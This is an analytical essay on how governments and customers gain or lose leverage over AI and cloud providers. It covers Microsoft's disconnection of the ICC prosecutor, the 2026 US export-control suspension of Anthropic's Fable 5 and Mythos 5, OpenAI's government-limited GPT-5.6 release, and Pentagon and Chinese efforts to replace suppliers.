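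The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, argued with the Iranian government for decades over profits and labour, and often responded with a new formula for calculating royalties. This shifted the dispute from who should control the oil to how much the company should pay, which experts could negotiate without disturbing British control. Yew and colleagues think encryption and data boundaries can work the same way today. When a government asks who can shut down its cloud, the provider may instead give a detailed answer about where it stores the data.

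Ownership did not give the oil states full control either. Foreign companies trained local workers to operate their equipment but kept most research and engineering elsewhere. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India, and Yew and colleagues ask how much of that training would be useful on another company's products. Their example is NeMo, Nvidia's software for building models. Anyone can download it, but using it in a finished product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Licences for a national data centre with 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year at the list price.

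Governments could measure how much skill a project leaves behind. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on the wages they pay Saudis, the training they give them and the research they do in the country. A government buying an AI factory could ask for the same figures, and separately count the skills that are useful with any supplier.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Oil companies came to extract a country's resource, whereas AI companies come to sell a product, and this difference mostly weakens the buyer. Saudi Arabia could take over Aramco and still have the oil, but a government that seized an OpenAI data centre would have ageing chips and no claim on the next model. Even a country that kept its oil could struggle to sell it. When Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, a British-led boycott stopped nearly all its exports. Open weights are the exception,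 because a country that has a copy can use it without shipping or selling anything abroad.

### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Trump's order threatened fines and prison for anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support."

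On 15 May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email. According to court staff cited in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His difficulties extended beyond American technology, because banks had also blocked his accounts in the United Kingdom, his home country.

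Microsoft did not comment at first. In June its president, Brad Smith, told reporters that the company's actions had not in any way involved ending services to the court (heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). He did not deny that Khan had lost his account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended the account, and that the company said it had decided this in consultation with the court. Microsoft also said it had since changed its policies and had not suspended the accounts of four ICC judges whom the United States sanctioned in June.

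In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further, telling the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's service, according to the transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company repeated that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and that it had never suspended services to the court itself.

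It is still unclear who disconnected the account and how much choice the court had, but this matters less than the dispute suggests. The sanctions made it dangerous for Microsoft to serve Khan, and Microsoft stopped serving him, whoever made the decision. If the court made it, it did so knowing what could happen to its supplier.

In October 2025, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Benjamin Thorne, a specialist in international criminal law, warned in *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (University of Reading, 2025) that the court's platform for managing evidence might remain vulnerable.

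### Promises to European customers, and the objection to them

Two weeks before the report about Khan, Smith had promised that Microsoft would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. If Microsoft lost, European partners could use computer code that it would store in Switzerland, Fortune reported. In *One year on*, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) write that the promise is now legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Microsoft has also arranged for Delos Cloud, a German company, to help keep services running in a crisis.

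These promises would probably not have helped Khan. They concern an order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, whereas the sanctions targeted one man. The ICC is also neither a national government nor the European Commission.

The wider objection is that a European board and European servers do not change who owns the company. Charlie Maynard, a British MP, told Milward that the US government had "a much bigger stick" than anyone else, and that Microsoft would therefore obey it in the end. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, added that the White House, which now uses tariffs as a weapon, might one day suspend cloud services. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director had already told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened so far.

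*The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, a critical post on the blog flyingpenguin, distinguishes between two orders that the US government can give Microsoft. The government can demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it, under the CLOUD Act of 2018. It can also use a sanctions order to make the company cut a customer off. Encryption helps against a demand for data if the customer keeps the keys, but it does nothing to keep a service running. It also protects archived data better than data sent to an AI model, because the model has to work on readable text. To protect that text, the customer has to trust special hardware that decrypts it only inside a sealed part of the chip.

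Milward told the committee that cutting off customers would ruin Microsoft's business, and that the United States has little reason to damage one of its largest exports. Milward also said that Microsoft would defend its government customers in the US courts, and that it could supply Azure Local, a system on the customer's premises that can run without a connection for a time and for some kinds of work.

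Maynard was asking what Microsoft would do under orders, and the commercial answer explains only why it would not want to cut anyone off. The legal answer is better, though courts can be slow. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon, and a wait that long would disrupt a ministry without email or AI. Judges may also be more reluctant to suspend sanctions than a contracting decision. The code in Switzerland could help customers more than the lawsuit, but only if European engineers already know how to run it, because an order to stop helping the customer might also forbid Microsoft to teach them.

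Customers also have to consider the company's own decisions. In September 2025 Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to some of its services after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Yew and colleagues cite this as evidence that cloud companies keep a kind of sovereign power over their customers. Many people will approve of Microsoft's decision, but a defence ministry in Warsaw or Jakarta will also see that a supplier can withdraw a service for its own reasons. A disconnected system or a downloaded model would protect the ministry from that too.

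Microsoft keeps that power as long as it runs the cloud, so the US government can still order Microsoft to use it. Microsoft has promised European governments that it would sue the US government over such an order. But the US government is also a Microsoft customer, and in May it cleared the company to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

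## Whether cooperation protects a company from its own government

A company that accepts every lawful use gives up its say over how its home government uses a model, and presumably expects steadier treatment in return. Deferring makes sense if the company gets that treatment. Otherwise it faces the same risks as a company that argues, and has set fewer limits on how its model is used. The best evidence so far comes from two releases in June 2026. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department made it withdraw its newest models. OpenAI had signed the Pentagon's contract and had no comparable dispute with the administration, yet within two weeks the White House asked it to hold back its own new model.

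### A model held back and a voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. A review by Epoch AI in June found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

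Mythos led an administration that had opposed regulating AI towards some kind of review. According to The Next Web, an early draft of an executive order proposed a mandatory 90-day review. President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology." On 2 June he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409.

Under this order, a developer may ask the government whether a new model is a "covered frontier model." If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," whom the two sides choose. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes the clause on timing. The public gets the model after these partners and so may wait longer than 30 days. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or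 preclearance for new models.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The government had until August to write its review framework, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow, but it still let officials test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute among the testers, who spent thousands of hours in total.

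At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that later sued for records.

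Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked connections from other countries, but a Canadian student in Boston would still have had access, and each answer she received might have broken the law. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

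The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's position as described by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the weakness as grave and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

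An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic could meet Sacks's complaint by repairing the safeguards, but if the worry was unprotected government computers, nothing it did would be enough until officials had secured them.

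Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government assesses frontier models itself, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body. He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said it did not need their review.

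Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that the government had initially given it only verbal evidence. In Anthropic's tests of other models, several less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack. The company argued that almost nobody could release a frontier model if the government recalled every model with a similar weakness. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

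These tests were Anthropic's own, but they have some support from within the government. According to Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, the *New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. The government left GPT-5.5 on the market. Anthropic therefore has the stronger case about this particular weakness. It is a separate question whether anyone should sell a model this good at hacking with imperfect safeguards, and Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a method that broadly defeats those safeguards.

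The government's motive is unclear. Pete Hegseth, who had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, publicly celebrated the order, and the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But officials could have both disliked the company and been genuinely alarmed.

### What it took to get the models back

The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use it. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

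By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

The company also made several promises to the government:

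- officials will get earlier access to models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests;
- Anthropic will report serious weaknesses quickly and share its threat reports before it publishes them;
- it will assign staff and a large amount of computing power to joint research;
- it will help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

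Anthropic calls these commitments rather than conditions, and some of them extend testing it had done with the government for nearly two years. But it announced them together with the end of the controls, and Lutnick had mentioned the company's willingness to work on security standards when he reopened Mythos 5. A company whose main product is offline cannot easily refuse such requests.

### OpenAI's staged release

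OpenAI had been briefing officials on GPT-5.6 for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices then asked the company to limit the release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration reportedly wanted its intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model (TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*).

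OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), arguing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company said it was going along because that was the best way to reach a broad release soon.

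CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a "green light," but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted."

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with the administration | In court over its designation as a supply-chain risk | Supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks, with no comparable quarrel |
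| Contact before launch | Government testing of the safeguards | A month of briefings |
| What the government asked for | Repair or withdrawal of a model already on sale | Limits on a model not yet on sale |
| Response | Refusal, by the government's account | Agreement, with a public objection |
| Legal instrument | Export control order | None made public |
| Effect on customers | Nobody could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks | About 20 companies had access at first, and everyone after 13 days |

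OpenAI's good relations with the government did not let it decide when to release its model or to whom, but they may have got it gentler treatment. The company received a request instead of an order with a ninety-minute deadline, its foreign engineers could keep working on the model, and no customer lost a tool it was already using. A software firm waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5, while one that had built a product on Fable 5 on Wednesday had to find a replacement on Friday night.

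Some of this difference has nothing to do with cooperation, because delaying a model is easier than recalling one. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, and might not have consented without that example. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had quarreled with the Pentagon and refused to withdraw its model, and it is hard to tell which led to the order. The most informative case would be a company on good terms with the administration that refused a request like the one OpenAI received, but there is no known case of this.

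At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that any company tempted to ignore the executive order's procedure now knows about them. A developer that stays away can therefore expect trouble, but taking part doesn't guarantee that it may release its model. White House goodwill toward a company also doesn't bind Congress, as Nvidia found in the Senate.

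For a company choosing between the five courses, cooperation probably makes government intervention milder but not much less likely. That helps a developer whose customers need the service every day. It is a weaker reason to give up limits on military use, because the request to OpenAI was unrelated to those limits and came despite the company's Pentagon contract.

### When a conversation counts as an export

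US export controls reach foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their home country. If a French engineer on a work visa copies a model's controlled weights from one computer to another at an office in San Francisco, her employer needs a licence to let her have them, even though they never leave the building. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

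Officials usually have to publish a new rule and invite comments on it, but they can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

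The law applies much more clearly to the engineer with the weights than to a customer. A Canadian nurse in Boston who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and that in 2016 it said potential access to a technology is not a "release." The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

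The department could argue that access does give the technology away, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But object code can also be reverse-engineered, and the rule still doesn't count its release as a deemed export. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any kind of answer. Rozenshtein notes that the House had voted in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

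The letter also relied on an odd rule. It cited a provision about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to every foreigner, so even a hospital in Toronto lost access. Christakis thinks the administration wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and used the only tool it had ready. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is for directing production, not for recalling a product, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a drug.

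If Christakis is right, the order worked as intended only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that checked passports could have kept its American customers online. Greenberg Traurig is already advising companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their systems send requests to a frontier model. As these checks improve, a government will be able to cut off foreigners without angering voters at home, which could make it more willing to do so.

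The company Legion LegalTech sued over the order on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, which may leave the courts little to decide. The department could then use the same legal theory again without a judge having ruled on it.

### A licensing system without a statute

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the executive branch now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. Congress has passed no law giving the executive branch this authority. An earlier essay in Just Security argued that the executive order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without such a law.

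No published rule requires a developer to ask permission, so the White House is formally correct that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies." But a developer that ignores an official request now risks losing its model overnight. The informal system also lacks the published test, deadline and way to appeal that help make an ordinary licence tolerable. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called it "almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

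Critics also worry about favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while leaving out its Democratic counterpart. Or a president could delay one company's model and clear one from a competitor in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if the list of partners stays secret.

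#### The secret framework

The executive order's review framework was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios reported that it does not cover open models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that large companies have read the framework, while the administration mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up that hopes to build a frontier model therefore has to plan for a review that only its biggest competitors have seen.

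Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued when the agencies did not produce it. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with the group in September.

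The government did have to supply an index of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was still approving early customers more than two months after the wide release of GPT-5.6. The government cited a draft executive order from May when asked for the framework's legal basis. It is withholding the records on grounds including national security and the confidentiality of companies' customer lists.

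The framework was still secret in early November, and there is no sign that the White House has published it since. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists details the public does not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch. It is unclear whether an American developer can still arrange such testing without breaking its understanding with the White House.

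### The case for acting quickly and in secret

The danger behind these measures was real. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It had restricted Mythos Preview in April for much the same reason the government gave in June. According to DW, officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including Russia's and China's, would use such models to find weaknesses in software.

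Speed matters because an attacker can use a newly discovered weakness the same day. Congress takes months to pass a law, and even an ordinary regulation takes weeks. A private letter takes effect at once, and the government can withdraw it just as easily if the alarm proves false. Christakis, who criticises the administration's handling of the matter, says European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on such a credible warning. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

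Officials also have good reasons for some secrecy. If they had explained exactly how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, they would have told attackers what to try. If they published their tests, a developer could train its model to do badly on them to avoid being covered.

These arguments justify a short, confidential halt much better than they justify secret rules. A government can hide a dangerous technique and still publish who must submit a model, how long the review lasts and how to challenge the result. According to Protect Democracy, the executive order provided for classifying only the method of deciding which models are covered. A government can also act quickly and still have a judge review the decision a week later.

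The halt also harmed security, because banks, hospitals and software companies can use these models to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Critics quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. If weaker models could already do what alarmed the government, the order did little to hinder attackers and left defenders without their best tool for almost three weeks.

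Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, views the executive order more favourably. She thinks it created a basis for workable regulation but should have made the process mandatory. A mandatory system might suit cooperative companies better than the present one, because it would also bind competitors that prefer not to take part.

### "Kill switch" becomes a European word

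Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it "the materialisation of the 'kill switch'", meaning the power to shut down a digital service remotely and instantly. The council, an advisory body, had earlier cases in mind, such as Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after another Trump executive order. It still thought a large or lasting cutoff of ordinary office software and cloud hosting was unlikely, but it saw frontier models as different because the US government now treated them as strategic assets and set conditions on access to them.

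The council recommended that European governments prefer European suppliers when buying technology, reserve some of the computing power in publicly funded data centres for frontier research, and recruit foreign developers affected by the American restrictions. It warned that putting an American company's servers in France would not prevent a cutoff. Several products that American companies sell as protection against a cutoff have the same weakness.

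French politicians who agree on little else reacted similarly. Christakis quotes Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, calling France "a digital colony of the U.S.," while Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. A European Commission spokesperson said the order further showed the need for technological sovereignty, but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners. Euronews (2026) reported that allied governments arrived unsettled at the G7 summit in France the following week.

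Christakis objects that the withdrawal did not target Europe. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and Americans lost them at the same time as Europeans. The council's note misleadingly describes a suspension for users outside the United States. Christakis agrees that Europe's dependence is real, but he thinks a sovereignty policy should not rest on a mistaken account of why the models were withdrawn.

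He is probably right about the shutdown, but the way access was restored gives his European critics a better example of how an order can disadvantage foreign customers without targeting them. On 26 June the government reopened Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. When it lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic was still discussing with officials when Glasswing's international partners could return. A French power company defending its network would have waited longer than an American one, even though officials now considered the model safe enough to use.

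The reaction produced more speeches than policy, and no major European measure since the cutoff appears to have come directly from it. In early June, before the order, the European Commission had announced measures to strengthen Europe's chip and cloud industries, so those were not a response. Procurement rules and data centres take years, and the restoration on 1 July removed much of the urgency.

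Chinese developers could gain sooner from customers' doubts about American models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions may slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A company in Jakarta that can download a good Chinese model may not want to build its business on an American one that can suddenly become unavailable.

### What the next Congress could change

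Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their quickest option is to investigate. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress, so the exemptions used to withhold the framework from Protect Democracy would not stop a committee from obtaining it. The president could claim executive privilege instead. A committee might then subpoena the companies that have read the framework, and a developer that had cooperated with the White House would have to choose between defying Congress and going against the White House.

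Kessler's bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Congress could also require the bureau to notify it of every is-informed letter as a condition of the increase. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has already complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans share his doubts about the bureau. At the July hearing, Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should look harder at its policies before paying for more enforcement.

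Changing the law is harder because President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. The Center for American Progress proposes a statute that would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model. It would require disclosure, provide access to the courts and perhaps let Congress reverse the decision. The center sees two existing bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. Any bill not enacted by January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

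Legislators would also have to decide whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Counting it as one would give the Commerce Department firm authority over every foreign customer of every American developer. Otherwise, the department would lose the only tool that worked in June, and legislators would need to give it another.

How much a company gains by cooperating would depend on the details of the statute. Suppose a statute gave officials 30 days to test a model, required written reasons for any halt and let a judge review those reasons within two weeks. Under that statute, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to fix, and OpenAI could have refused to let the government approve its customers without worrying that an order might follow the same day.

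## How easily governments and customers can replace a company

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it had some room to bargain because no other company's model was yet running on the military's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had been the only AI company cleared for classified work until xAI signed its own agreement that month. A company can hold out against a government or a large customer only while losing its product would set them back. The size of the setback depends on how much the customer gets from the product and how long it would take to find a substitute.

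### The cost of waiting for a substitute

Suppose a government gets $50 million of value a month from a supplier's model, after paying for it. If the government excluded the supplier, the supplier would lose $250 million of business. A replacement would take eight months, so the government would lose 8 × $50 million = $400 million. The government has more to lose, so the supplier can hold out for better terms. If a replacement took only two months, the government would lose $100 million and could hold out instead. The two losses are equal at five months.

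Either side can change these numbers in advance. The government could keep a second supplier ready, which would cut the wait from eight months to two and save $300 million in a break. If it expects a one-in-ten chance of a break, that preparation is worth up to $30 million. The supplier can lower the government's cost by continuing to serve it until the replacement is ready. Anthropic offered to do this, which made its refusal less dangerous for the armed forces but gave up much of its bargaining power.

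The example leaves out precedent. A government might accept a loss of $400 million to stop its next ten suppliers from asking for the same exemption. It also leaves out reputation. A supplier that refuses may attract customers who like its limits or lose others who dislike quarrels with governments. Domestic politics matters too, because a president who has attacked a company in public will find it awkward to take the company back, whatever the cost of replacing it. The example also ignores how much each side can afford to lose. The Pentagon could absorb $400 million easily, while losing $250 million would bankrupt many start-ups.

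### The Pentagon and Claude

On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's AI work, said that "about 90%" of its classified work had moved from Claude to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also said all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months before and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On that schedule, replacing Claude would take about seven months. That is longer than the five months at which the losses are equal in the example, but the Pentagon kept using Claude during the move, so it did not have to go seven months without a model.

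The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. Michael had already said in August that "over 90%" of Anthropic's software was gone from the department's systems, in remarks quoted by Harici, a Turkish news site, and the figure had not risen by September. He may have been counting different things, since one remark was about all systems and the other about classified work. The last tenth may also have been the hardest to replace. If the Pentagon used Claude in 100 systems and 90 of them only summarised documents, it could move those 90 and still have most of the difficult work left. But Maven moved early and was presumably among the harder systems to change, which is evidence against this second explanation.

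Officials' forecasts also differed. MeriTalk reported that Michael expected minimal disruption because the department was already bringing in other models. But on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using Claude through Maven (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026).

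Some of the delay has little to do with how good the new model is. It needs security approval and has to be installed on networks cut off from the internet. Engineers then have to connect it to the right data and rewrite instructions they had tuned for Claude. If Maven uses a model to turn a field report into a map entry, for example, someone has to check that the new model puts the entry in the right place.

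It is less clear whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. This is weak evidence, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the decision to leave. Another US official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that he or she can do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, a platform that did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude would probably have been slow on that platform too, so the difference in time doesn't measure how Claude compares with its replacements.

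The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, is the exception to the claim that the military can do without Anthropic. In June, three months after the supply-chain designation, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) described a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. Later that month, some parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In August, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site, reported that the agency was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks. This account of secret work is second-hand and deserves some caution.

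If the reports are broadly right, the Pentagon could replace Claude for reading documents but did not want to lose Mythos for hacking. Several companies sell models that read documents well, but Mythos was months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's bargaining power therefore probably varied by task, and for each task would last about as long as the company's lead.

The Pentagon's contractors are another reason to be careful with the 90 percent figure. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the August court ruling blocked Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Contractors may therefore still use Claude, perhaps even to write software they sell to the Pentagon, so the department could remove Claude from its own machines and still depend on it indirectly.

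The next replacement should be faster. Michael said in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never again rely on a single AI provider (Defense One, *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). It now has agreements with eight companies. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals and combatant commanders had also begun calling small AI start-ups. If three or four models are already installed and approved, the Pentagon might be able to drop one in weeks. That is bad for OpenAI, whose chief executive hoped that having the best models would make the government tolerate its safety filters.

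The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing how many requests each model handled for each task before and after the move, what the move cost, and any exemptions for Anthropic's models. It could also give the same 500 field reports to Claude and to its replacements, then have analysts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Without such a test, nobody outside the department can tell whether the new models do the work Claude did or whether the department now goes without it.

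### China and Nvidia

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business with little financial harm. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, was $17.1 billion, or 13 percent of its total. Its licensed chip sales there were small even before it stopped them in November 2026, but its total sales still grew rapidly. Other customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, so it can soon sell them the chips it does not sell in China.

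China cannot easily replace Nvidia. Huawei's 910C, its main AI chip in 2025, performs about 780 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion and moves data to and from its memory about 50 percent faster. The 910C is therefore a tolerable substitute for the H200, the best chip Nvidia has had permission to sell in China. It is not a tolerable substitute for the newer chips American developers buy.

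Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and can perform about 300 quadrillion operations a second. Nvidia's GB200 system reaches about 180 quadrillion with 72 chips, so each Nvidia chip does about three times as much work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's system also needed nearly four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a problem there than it would be in many countries. But China is short of chips, so using five times as many is a serious problem.

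Jeffrey Kessler, the US export control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Those chips would have the processing power of roughly 470,000 H100s, adding almost a quarter to the two million or so that China had at the end of 2025. At the October quarter's rate, Nvidia's licensed sales would come to about 320,000 H200s a year, at the assumed price of $30,000 each. Huawei's planned output is larger than this legal supply from Nvidia, which China has just lost. But Huawei may not meet its plan, and even that output would be a small fraction of Nvidia's worldwide output.

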